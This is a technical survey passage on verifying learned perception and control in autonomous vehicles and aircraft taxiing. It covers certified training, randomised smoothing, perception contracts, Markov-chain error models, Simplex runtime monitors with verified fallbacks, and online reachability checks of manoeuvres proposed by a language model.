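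Another benchmark tries to cover more varied scenes by adding a second network that generates images. This generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The verification tool must prove that the first network's distance estimate stays close to the requested distance. This requirement is much more useful for driving than robustness to pixel changes. The winning tool proved it in 8 of 21 queries and found counterexamples in 12. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and somebody would have to show separately that these resemble real camera images.

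Useful requirements are easier to state when the inputs have physical meanings. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. Some of the verification queries test whether the estimate changes in the right direction as a reading changes, and others test whether it stays within an expected range. Seven tools solved all 62 queries.

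### Training networks to be verifiable

Engineers can make verification easier by training the network for it. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on each example. Certified training also bounds the outputs over a small region around each example, and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. In the two-input example, this would favour weights for which even the simple interval bounds are tight.

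The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool can prove local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with a recent method. Two sets of results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, show the cost of robustness:

| Network and ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Queries that timed out |
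|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the standard network's accuracy from 83.5% to 57.2%. An ordinary classifier can get well over 90% of these photographs right. A car whose camera misidentified two in five objects would be unsafe no matter how robust its answers were.

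At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. This may be partly because the verification tool, which had 1,000 seconds per query, ran out of time on more than twice as many queries for the wide network. If all the unfinished queries turned out to be robust, the wide network would have the higher certified accuracy, at 74.6% to 72.6%. Across all six networks, the tool did not finish 2,994 of 60,000 queries.

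### Statistical certificates

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for networks too large to verify exactly. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original picture barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the most common answer if the majority is large enough.

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning answer with probability p greater than one half, then no change smaller than

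R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the picture.

Suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.993, which makes R about 0.62. For a colour picture of 52 by 52 pixels, this allows every value to change by about 1.7/255, or a single value to change by 0.62.

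The formula for R is proved, but p is estimated from a sample, so there is up to a one in a thousand chance that the certificate is wrong. A successful branch-and-bound proof has no such sampling error. The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network. A car that processed 30 pictures a second with 1,000 copies of each would have to run the network 30,000 times a second. But smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works for a network of any size or design.

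Some competition tools also use sampling. NNV has an optional method that can handle larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox reports a property as proved if it finds no violation among the outputs it has sampled and optimised. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox solved all the queries in two benchmarks but made two errors on the 21 queries about generated vehicle pictures.

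### A small verifiable module attached to a large network

Corsi and colleagues propose another way to use networks that are too large to verify. Their system, FEARL, has a large controller that interprets camera images and written instructions, and a small safety module that chooses the robot's action. They verify only the safety module, which has two layers of 32 units.

The safety module receives readings from simple sensors, such as distances measured by laser, and a short list of numbers from the controller, each of which must lie between −1 and 1. A typical requirement is that, for every possible list of these numbers, the module must not choose "forward" when the sensors show an obstacle just ahead. If this holds, the module will follow the rule even when the controller misreads the image or the instructions.

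This design avoids the problem of having no specification for pictures. A laser can measure the distance to a pedestrian without identifying them as one, so the rule about obstacles doesn't need to define what pedestrians look like. But Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't express requirements that depend on recognising something, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table. For a car, giving way to a pedestrian who is waiting to cross would be such a requirement.

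The researchers used the tool ε-ProVe to find the parts of the input space where the module follows the rules. In the rest of that space, a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The researchers tested the system on three simulated tasks, one with two different controllers.

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Verification time | Violation rate without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
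|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple playground | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor navigation, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor navigation, existing robot model | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor navigation | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the shield, no violations occurred in any task. The shield usually reduced performance only slightly, but the existing robot model's success rate fell by 12 percentage points, even though the shield replaced only about 1% of its actions.

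The researchers also tested a version on a real wheeled robot. It reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs both with and without the shield. It collided in 5 of the runs without the shield and in none of the runs with it. The result is encouraging, but with only 18 shielded runs, the true collision rate could still be about 15%.

The certificate is also weaker than a full proof, because ε-ProVe relies on sampling. In the simulations, the target was at least 99.99% confidence that the module breaks the rules on no more than 0.5% of the certified region. The 0.5% is measured by volume in the input space, and a robot may spend much of its time in a small part of that space. Corsi and colleagues account for this in their bound on the violation rate, which multiplies the 0.5% by the certified share and by the highest concentration of the robot's time in any part of the space. For indoor navigation with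 the custom controller, a concentration 50 times the average would raise the bound to about 20%.

An exact tool could remove the sampling error, and the module has far fewer units than an ACAS Xu network. However, the outdoor version has 131 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu, so it might not be easy to verify over such large regions. Even an exact proof would cover only the module's choice of action at a single moment. Whether the robot then avoids the obstacle also depends on its speed, brakes and sensor accuracy.

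## Bringing learned perception into a proof about the whole vehicle

A proof about a neural network alone doesn't establish that the vehicle will stop in time. Researchers therefore also try to prove properties of the whole closed loop, which runs from the camera image to the network's estimate, then to the controller's command and the vehicle's next position.

### Two missing formulas

A complete proof about this loop would need a formula that defines which pictures show a pedestrian, and nobody can write one, just as nobody can for pictures of dogs.

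The proof would also need a formula for the camera. In the wall example, the car's position and speed determine everything the controller receives. But a pedestrian 20 metres ahead can produce an enormous number of images, depending on the light, the weather, the pedestrian's clothes and the dirt on the lens. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes the camera as a map from each state of the world to a probability distribution over images. This definition is exact, but nobody knows what the distribution is.

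Requirements on the vehicle are much easier to write. Much of the research uses TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways. TaxiNet uses a picture from an onboard camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. Păsăreanu and colleagues use two requirements from Boeing, that the aircraft stay within 8 metres of the centreline and that its heading stay within 35 degrees of it. The methods below keep such requirements and replace the camera, the network or both with something that can be used in a proof.

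### Following the network and the vehicle together

If a network is small and its inputs are physical quantities, reachability analysis can cover the network and the vehicle together. The tool starts with a box of possible positions and headings and bounds the commands the network can give anywhere in that box. It then calculates every state the vehicle could reach before the next decision, and repeats the process from those states. If the reachable set eventually fits inside the starting box, and every set along the way is safe, the vehicle is safe for unlimited time.

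*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) gives numbers for an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s, has 5 metres between its front and back wheels, and chooses a steering angle once a second. The angle in degrees is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

where p is the estimated distance from the centreline in metres and θ is the estimated heading in degrees. Suppose the aircraft is 2 to 3 metres from the centreline and parallel to it. Suppose also that a tool has shown that the network's estimate of p will be between 1.5 and 3.5 metres and its estimate of θ will be zero. The steering angle is then between −1.11 and −2.59 degrees. After one second, the aircraft points between 1.1 and 2.6 degrees towards the centreline and is between 1.89 and 2.95 metres from it.

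This new box is larger than it needs to be. Its outer edge combines a start at 3 metres with the weakest steering, although the network probably steers harder at 3 metres than at 2. This excess accumulates and can cause false alarms. *Scalable Surrogate Verification* reduces the excess by joining several rounds of the loop into one larger network, but the larger network is harder to verify.

The proof still has to account for the camera. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz and Corso (2021) trained a second network to generate plausible runway pictures from the aircraft's position and heading. Connecting this generator to the controller produces a network with only a few inputs, which existing tools can analyse. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

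The proof covers only what the generator can produce, as with the generated vehicle pictures in the verification competition. The controller was also much simpler than TaxiNet. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that the earlier work shrank the pictures so that a small network could process them, and replaced the original generator with a more compact one. The 2024 paper analyses the motion in continuous time, whereas checks at separate moments could miss an aircraft that leaves the runway between them.

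Reachability analysis can also run backwards from a failure. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) computes the states from which a taxiing aircraft will leave the runway, once with the actual network and once with a hypothetical error-free network. Perception errors account for any states found only with the actual network, and many of these are near the runway's edges. In one type of failure, the network mistook a runway marking for the centreline.

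Automated search can find failures like this with less work. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues found conditions in which Boeing's system strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. They used these cases to retrain the network, which eliminated several types of failure. But a search can't show that no failures remain.

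### Perception contracts

A perception contract doesn't describe pictures at all. It limits the difference between the true state of the world and the network's estimate. For distance, it might be

|measured gap − true gap| ≤ 3 metres.

Engineers can then use the usual rule for joining contracts to prove that the vehicle is safe if the contract holds, and separately collect evidence that the network meets the contract. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for calculating how accurate perception must be for the closed loop to be safe, which gives the people who train the network a target.

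In the highway proof, a car following another at 30 m/s needed a gap of at least 55.1 metres before it could accelerate. If the measured gap may be wrong by up to 3 metres, it must be at least 58.1 metres to guarantee a true gap of 55.1. If the speed of the car ahead is also measured at 30 m/s but may be as low as 29, that car's stopping distance could be 3.7 metres shorter, so the required measured gap rises to 61.8 metres. The highway theorem needs no other change.

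No margin protects against a car the network fails to detect. The controller then measures the gap to a car further ahead, or finds no car, and accelerates. The contract therefore needs another guarantee, for example that perception reports every vehicle within 150 metres in the same lane. This guarantee can be stated exactly because it refers to vehicles rather than pixels. But proving that a network meets it would again require a model of every picture the camera might take, so in practice the evidence comes from tests.

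The contract must also cover how objects move. The highway proof needs only the position and speed of the car ahead, because that car stays in its lane and can't brake harder than B. Pedestrians can step into the road from the side, so the planner also needs information about where they might go.

### The contract that failed in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software tracked her from then on, but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to predict that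 she would cross in front of the car. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The car was travelling at roughly 20 m/s, so it was about 110 metres away when it detected her. Braking at 5 m/s² would have stopped it in 40 metres. The software did not predict an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 24 metres away and would have had to brake at more than 8 m/s² to stop in time. It then delayed braking for another second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms.

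A contract that covered only detection would have held for most of those 5.6 seconds. The failure was in prediction. The planner relied on perception to supply a region containing every place that each object might soon occupy, and Herzberg walked outside the region predicted for her. A better contract would make this region independent of the label. While an object's classification was uncertain, the region would have to include everywhere a pedestrian might go. The planner would then slow down more often, sometimes unnecessarily.

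The one-second delay was a separate fault, in the planner. At 20 m/s, it adds 20 metres to the stopping distance.

These contracts describe only part of what went wrong. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

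A perception contract either holds or fails, and if it fails, the proof gives no guarantee. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead calculate how likely the vehicle is to fail, given how often the network makes each kind of error. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled pictures and sorted its estimates into five positions and three headings. The table shows the results for headings.

| True heading | Pictures | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
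|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace both the camera and the network. When the model aircraft points straight ahead, for example, the controller receives the estimate "left" with probability 0.304. Combining the percentages with simple rules for steering and motion gives a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the probability of each next state. A model checker can then calculate the probability that the aircraft breaks a requirement within a given number of steps.

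The published probabilities are enough to calculate the first two steps by hand. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and points straight ahead. The controller should hold its course, but because of errors in the estimated position and heading, it does so only 61% of the time. It turns right 27% of the time and left 12%. After a right turn, in the model, the aircraft is to the right of the centreline and points right. The controller then has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which would take the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. The probability of breaking the heading requirement by turning right twice is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. The model is coarse, since a single turn changes the heading by a whole category, but it shows how perception errors lead to wrong turns.

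The size of this model depends on the number of categories, not the size of the network, so the method works for networks far too large to verify exactly. Checking whether the aircraft leaves the taxiway within 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

However, the answer is only as accurate as the measured percentages. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for sampling error, but could cover only four steps within their two-hour limit. They also ignored errors that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never mistook left for right in 2,101 pictures, so this error has zero probability in the model, although a sample of that size is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.14%.

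### Ten misses in a row

The Markov chain also assumes that each estimate depends only on the aircraft's current position and heading, not on earlier errors. This assumption can make a system look far safer than it is.

Suppose a network fails to detect a pedestrian in one frame out of every 1,000. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. Ten frames last a third of a second at 30 frames a second, so under that assumption the network would practically never miss a pedestrian for that long.

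Now suppose that the network detects 999 out of 1,000 pedestrians in every frame, but never detects the remaining one because of their unusual coat. The miss rate per frame is still 0.001, but the probability of ten misses in a row is now also 0.001, which is 10²⁷ times higher than the first answer. In a less extreme case, if each miss were followed by another with a probability of 0.9, ten misses in a row would have a probability of 0.001 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.0004.

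The second and third cases are more realistic, because successive frames show almost the same scene. The coat, the shadow or the low sun that caused one miss is usually still there in the next frame. A test set of unrelated photographs would give the same miss rate in all three cases, so engineers have to test on video to tell them apart.

Păsăreanu and colleagues, for example, added a simple runtime monitor to TaxiNet that rejects pictures on which the network is likely to be wrong. It rejected 17.9% of the pictures. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and in the published model it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. The real probability is probably higher, because a second picture of the same patch of glare is likely to fail the same check.

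### What happens when conditions change

A measured error rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of pictures stays the same and that their data represent it. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

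They then built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and analysed runs of 40 steps. They required at least a 90% probability that the aircraft started on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The table shows the highest probability of straying too far from the centreline.

| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
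| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Single error rate from all pictures | 30.7% |

The single rate from all the pictures overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and greatly understates it in the dark. An airport that relied on this rate might allow the system to operate at night, though perhaps it should allow operation only by day.

Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when nobody knows in which order the conditions will occur. They look for a condition on the probabilities of the aircraft's possible states that every stretch of bright or dark taxiing preserves, provided the aircraft hasn't already failed. This is an invariant about probabilities. If each stretch that starts with this condition has a failure probability of at most ε, then k stretches in any order have a failure probability of at most

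1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For example, if ε is 3%, the bound for ten stretches is 26%.

The same method was applied to a simulated model racing car that estimates its position from laser measurements. From a good starting position, the worst-case probability of failure was 6.9% for four right turns in a row and 33.8% for four left turns. An average over both kinds of turn would also have hidden this difference.

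Somebody must still think of the relevant conditions and collect data for each. A model that covers only bright and dark light is not reliable for snow, and the rates within each category can also change.

Peper and colleagues propose a way to check whether old measurements still apply. They give each error probability a range instead of a single value, and calculate the lowest probability of success that these ranges allow. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that its error rates fall within the old ranges. They combine the two probabilities in a statement such as "with 70% confidence, the system succeeds at least 58% of the time".

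They tested this on a simulated agent that had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. In four tests under the original conditions, the agent always succeeded, and the method gave between 65% and 78% confidence that the old model still applied. They then added a constant error to the estimates, using ten different sizes of error. The success rate fell to 50.5% with the smallest error and to 2.5% with the largest, and the method gave zero confidence each time.

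This was an easy test, because Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes that they could not clearly classify as inside or outside the model. The confidence figures are also medians over all the agent's possible positions, so the old model could be wrong for many positions without lowering the median much. The guarantee was conservative, with a success rate of at least 58% under conditions in which the agent never failed. They name scalability as the main limitation, and their examples have only two-dimensional state spaces.

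### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

Engineers can prove some of a car's components correct but can only test others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines both kinds of evidence in one argument. Engineers write a contract for each component and support it with a proof checked by the theorem prover Lean 4, tests in simulation, or an explicit assumption, such as a manufacturer's guarantee. The tool then calculates what follows for the whole system and lists the evidence behind each step.

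A test result has two numbers, a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds and the confidence in that bound. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, both hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This formula is valid even if the failures are related, so it avoids the mistake in the example of ten misses in a row. But the confidences are multiplied, which requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent.

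Their main case study is an emergency braking system that must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. Radar, a laser and a camera each measure the distance, and the system uses the median. The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same when there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the median is also off by at most 0.1 metres, because the median of three numbers lies between any two of them. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean, so they needed to simulate only the other conditions, which made up about 65% of the total.

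After eight hours of simulation, they had 99.9% confidence that perception was accurate throughout at least 95.59% of runs. They assumed, with the same confidence, that the brakes work as specified in at least 99% of runs, and they proved that the controller brakes whenever the measured distance is too small. The result for the whole car is 95.59 + 99 − 100, or 94.59%, with a confidence of 0.999², or 99.8%. When they ignored the manufacturers' guarantees and tested perception in all conditions for the same time, the result was only 91.55%.

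The published counts raise doubts about this comparison. With the guarantees, perception failed in 197 of 3,643 simulated runs, and the proof covered another 1,876 runs without simulation, for an overall failure rate of 3.6%. If the guarantees hold in the simulator, testing all conditions should give about the same rate, but in that test perception failed in 220 of 3,594 runs, or 6.1%. This difference is too large to be due to chance. Either the simulated sensors did not meet their guarantees or the two tests differed in some other way, and the discrepancy accounts for most of the improvement from 91.55% to 94.59%.

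The case study also contains no learned perception. Its "camera" adds random noise to the true distance, so its errors are much simpler than a real network's. Vin and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the simulated system and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

Their other case study is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It never failed in simulation, so the statistics are easy to check. If n independent runs all succeed, the lower bound on the success rate with 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). Eight hours of testing in all conditions gave 1,752 successful runs and a bound of 99.61%. Proofs covered about half the conditions, which raised the number of runs that counted as successful to 3,718 and the bound to 99.81%. Claude Code wrote the Lean proofs in a few minutes, whereas the proofs for the braking system had taken people a long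 time. Lean checks every proof the same way, regardless of who or what wrote it.

These bounds are still much looser than a car would need. To show with the same confidence that the drone fails in at most one run in a million, engineers would need about 6.9 million runs without a failure. At the speed of this experiment, that would take 3.6 years of simulation without the proofs and 1.7 years with them.

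## Guarding an unverified controller with a verified monitor and fallback

Nobody can yet prove that a large network will drive safely, but a car can use one if a simpler program takes over in time. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) describes its three parts. An unverified controller, often a learned one, drives most of the time. A fallback controller does something simple, such as braking. A runtime monitor switches to the fallback before the car enters a state from which the fallback might not be able to keep it safe.

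### The safety argument

The proof relies on a recoverable set of states. From any state in this set, the fallback keeps the car safe and within the set from then on. At each check, the monitor leaves the unverified controller in charge only if every state the car could reach before the next check is in the set. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

The car is always safe, by induction. It starts in the recoverable set, where every state is safe. If it is in the set at one check, it stays there until the next, because the monitor leaves the unverified controller in charge only after establishing that the car will remain in the set, and otherwise the fallback keeps it there.

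This argument says nothing about how the unverified controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof.

The wall controller from the start of this report already fits this design. Its recoverable set is p + v²/(2B) ≤ S, its fallback is full braking, and its test on acceleration is the monitor's check. At 20 m/s, with brakes of 5 m/s², acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and a check every tenth of a second, a network may stay in charge if at least 42.8 metres remain. The guarantee can fail in several ways:

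- **Late switching.** Suppose the command to brake takes an extra 0.2 seconds to reach the brakes. The car may then accelerate for 0.3 seconds and needs 48.5 metres. With only 42.8, it hits the wall at about 7.6 m/s.
- **Slow sensing.** Suppose the position measurement is 0.15 seconds old. The car has travelled 3 metres since then, so a measured distance of 42.8 metres is really 39.8. The car needs 40 metres to stop even if it brakes immediately.
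- **A wrong recoverable set.** Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². Stopping now takes 50 metres, but the formula still counts a car with 40 metres left as recoverable. That car would hit the wall at about 9 m/s.

Engineers can allow for known delays by adding them to the interval between checks and widening the margin. They can correct the recoverable set only if they know how weak the brakes might be.

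Nesti and colleagues also address delays in the hardware. Networks usually run on graphics processors under a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, where response times vary. They put the monitor and fallback in an isolated part of the same chip that can run a real-time operating system. The monitor can then switch to the fallback if the network misses a deadline. They warn that switching repeatedly between two controllers can make a system unstable. One remedy is to require a larger margin for returning control to the network than for taking it away.

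In tests on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, the fallback prevented failures caused by the learned controller. The pendulum's recoverable set could be calculated from its equations of motion. For the rover, limits on quantities such as speed and distance were set by hand, because it is hard to write equations that include every hazard. The rover therefore has a Simplex architecture without the full proof.

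### Checking each planned trajectory

A recoverable set for traffic has to account for other road users. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue that engineers can't verify every traffic situation in advance. For ten nearby road users and five lanes, they count 63 variables. With 20 possible values for each, that makes 20⁶³, or about 10⁸², situations. Their software instead uses reachability analysis during the drive to check each trajectory the planner proposes:

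1. It computes every position that other road users could occupy over the next few seconds. It assumes that they obey certain traffic rules, such as not reversing in a lane, but drops an assumption for any road user who violates it.
2. It takes the first part of the planned trajectory and adds a fail-safe ending, such as swerving onto the shoulder.
3. It computes all the space the car could occupy along this combined path, allowing for sensor noise and steering errors, and checks that none of it overlaps with the positions from step 1.

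If the check succeeds, the car follows the first part of the plan while the software looks for a new ending. If it finds none in time, the car executes the old one. That ending is still safe, because the earlier check covered everything the other road users were allowed to do. This is the Simplex induction with a stored trajectory as the fallback. The software keeps the trajectory in redundant memory, so the car can use it even if the computer that runs the checks fails.

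The possible positions of other vehicles spread out quickly. In their tests, Pek and colleagues assumed other vehicles could accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s². A vehicle could then be up to 4 metres ahead of or behind where it would be at constant speed after one second, and up to 36 metres after three. Over long periods, the possible positions can block the whole road, so the software checks only a short stretch of each plan.

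The limits for pedestrians are more questionable. In the same tests, pedestrians could accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s², so someone standing at the kerb would take more than two seconds to reach a walking speed of 1.4 m/s. The guarantee doesn't cover anyone who accelerates faster, such as a child running after a ball.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested this approach in critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. They aimed for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that was unaware of other traffic. This demonstrates the induction argument well, because even a very bad planner did not make the car unsafe. Matthias Althoff, one of the researchers, said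 in the Technical University of Munich's announcement, *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, that the safety module did not reduce driving performance in simulations. But recorded road users can't react to the car, so such tests don't show how people would respond to its fail-safe manoeuvres.

Researchers have also used online checking on physical vehicles. According to *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019), an earlier project showed that online checking was feasible for automatic lane changes on a Cadillac SRX. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) proposes a fast reachability algorithm as the switching test in a Simplex architecture for a one-tenth-scale car.

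### Shields that block single actions

A shield checks individual actions instead of whole trajectories. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues published a well-known version for reinforcement learning in 2018. Engineers model the system with a finite number of states and work out in advance which states it can recover from, whatever its surroundings do. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead out of those states. This check is very fast, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of cars and lanes, so the model usually has to be coarse.

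*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the planner propose a second action when the monitor rejects its first. The monitor sends the planner information about the constraints the first action violated, such as the position of an obstacle. The fallback takes over only if the monitor rejects the second action too.

Bansal and colleagues prove that every action the car executes satisfies the safety constraints, because the original and revised actions must pass the check and the fallback action is assumed to be safe. But this theorem covers only one decision. For the induction to work, every accepted action must also leave the car in the recoverable set, and they explicitly assume this only for the fallback action. Engineers who use the design would have to add this requirement to the constraints.

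In a simulation where the planner had failed to detect an obstacle in its lane, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs with this kind of feedback. It succeeded when the planner started changing lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop.

### Proofs of layered fallbacks

Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Automated Driving*, write the whole architecture as a program and prove properties of it. They extend the logic that researchers used for the pull-over manoeuvre. In the extended logic,

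α →_A β

means that the program α runs as long as the condition A holds, and β takes over for good if A fails. A similar construct for Simplex also has a condition for returning control to α. Statements in the logic now have a fifth part, an assumption about the surroundings that must hold throughout, such as a limit on how hard the car ahead can brake.

To prove α →_A β safe for any program α, we must show that every state satisfying A is safe and that β can take over safely at the moment A fails. If the RSS distance rule supplies A, β is the proper response. β can also have its own fallback, which allows several layers. In the pull-over example, β could be the pull-over, with the layer that only avoids collisions as its fallback. The proof would have to show that this layer can take over safely at any point where the pull-over might fail.

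In this logic, the switch happens at the exact moment A becomes false. A real monitor checks only at intervals, so A needs a margin for the delay. The RSS distance already includes this margin as a response time.

The methods differ mainly in when the work takes place. With program logic, experts derive the conditions for each scenario beforehand, so the car only has to check some inequalities. Online reachability analysis needs no list of scenarios, but the car has to do much more computing while it drives. Eberhart and colleagues also point out that such an analysis proves a manoeuvre safe only in the situation the car is facing. A shield also requires most of the work in advance, but it uses a simpler model of the world.

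### The one-fifth-scale vehicle

*A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance* (Genin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2023) tested a verified fallback in simulation and on a one-fifth-scale vehicle. The main planner combined smoothness, progress and distance from obstacles into a single score, so it could accept a small safety margin for faster progress, and measurement noise could then cause a collision. The fallback intervenes when only a few actions could still avoid a collision. Its design came from the researchers' earlier work on aircraft collision avoidance.

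In demanding simulations, the fallback significantly reduced collisions. This result is weaker than the theorem, which rules out collisions as long as the vehicle and the obstacles move within assumed limits. If collisions still happened with the fallback in place, either the simulation exceeded those limits or the vehicle was already in a state where no action could prevent a collision.

### A language model that chooses manoeuvres

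*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies online checking to driving manoeuvres proposed by a large language model. The system describes the traffic to the model in words, and the model returns three ranked manoeuvres, each combining a choice of speed, such as accelerating or stopping, with a choice of lane. The system translates each manoeuvre into temporal logic, computes which safe states the car could reach while carrying it out, and picks the highest-ranked manoeuvre for which at least one such state always remains. If no manoeuvre passes, a fail-safe plan takes over.

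In one example, a car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first suggested accelerating into the right lane. That failed the check because the car would have had no safe states left after 2.4 seconds. The model's next choice, entering that lane at a steady speed, also failed. Its last choice, slowing down in the same lane, passed.

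Lin and colleagues then compared their system with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver, on simulated highways. Some versions of their system predicted only the most likely behaviour of other cars, while others accounted for all possible behaviour within set limits. The table shows the percentage of runs without a collision. Each percentage comes from 30 six-second runs.

| System | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic | Share of steps under fallback |
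|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | No fallback |
| Likely behaviour | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 6.5–7.3% |
| Likely behaviour, with traffic rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 25.0–26.1% |
| All possible behaviour | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.8–7.9% |
| All possible behaviour, with traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.8–26.9% |

Checking against only the most likely predicted behaviour did not reliably prevent crashes, and in lighter traffic it did worse than DiLu. Checking against all possible behaviour prevented every crash, with or without traffic rules.

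However, these results don't prove that the system is safe. The tool computes a set that may be larger than the true set of safe states. If the computed set is empty, the manoeuvre is impossible, but if it isn't empty, it may still contain no trajectory the car can follow. The guarantee therefore depends on a verified fail-safe plan. In the highway tests, the fallback was only a stronger version of the simulator's command to slow down.

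The language model was also slow. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 167 metres. A small version of Qwen3 took 0.67 seconds, which is more practical. The safety check took 0.033 seconds. Checking all twelve possible manoeuvres was faster than waiting for either model, so a car can find a safe manoeuvre without a language model and needs the model only to choose a good one.

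### When the monitor and planner share faulty perception

Most of these monitors receive a list of nearby objects from the car's perception software. If a network fails to detect a lorry, the planner drives towards it and the monitor approves the plan, because the lorry is missing from both calculations. This is the main objection to the approach. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three of them, the automated system did not detect a lorry, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. The fourth was the crash in Tempe.

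The solution is a separate obstacle detector that contains no neural network. It groups laser measurements into obstacles by their geometry, without classifying them. Collision avoidance doesn't require labels, because a car that stays out of all occupied space won't hit anything. The algorithm also needs little computation. It processed about 170,000 laser points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a small onboard computer.

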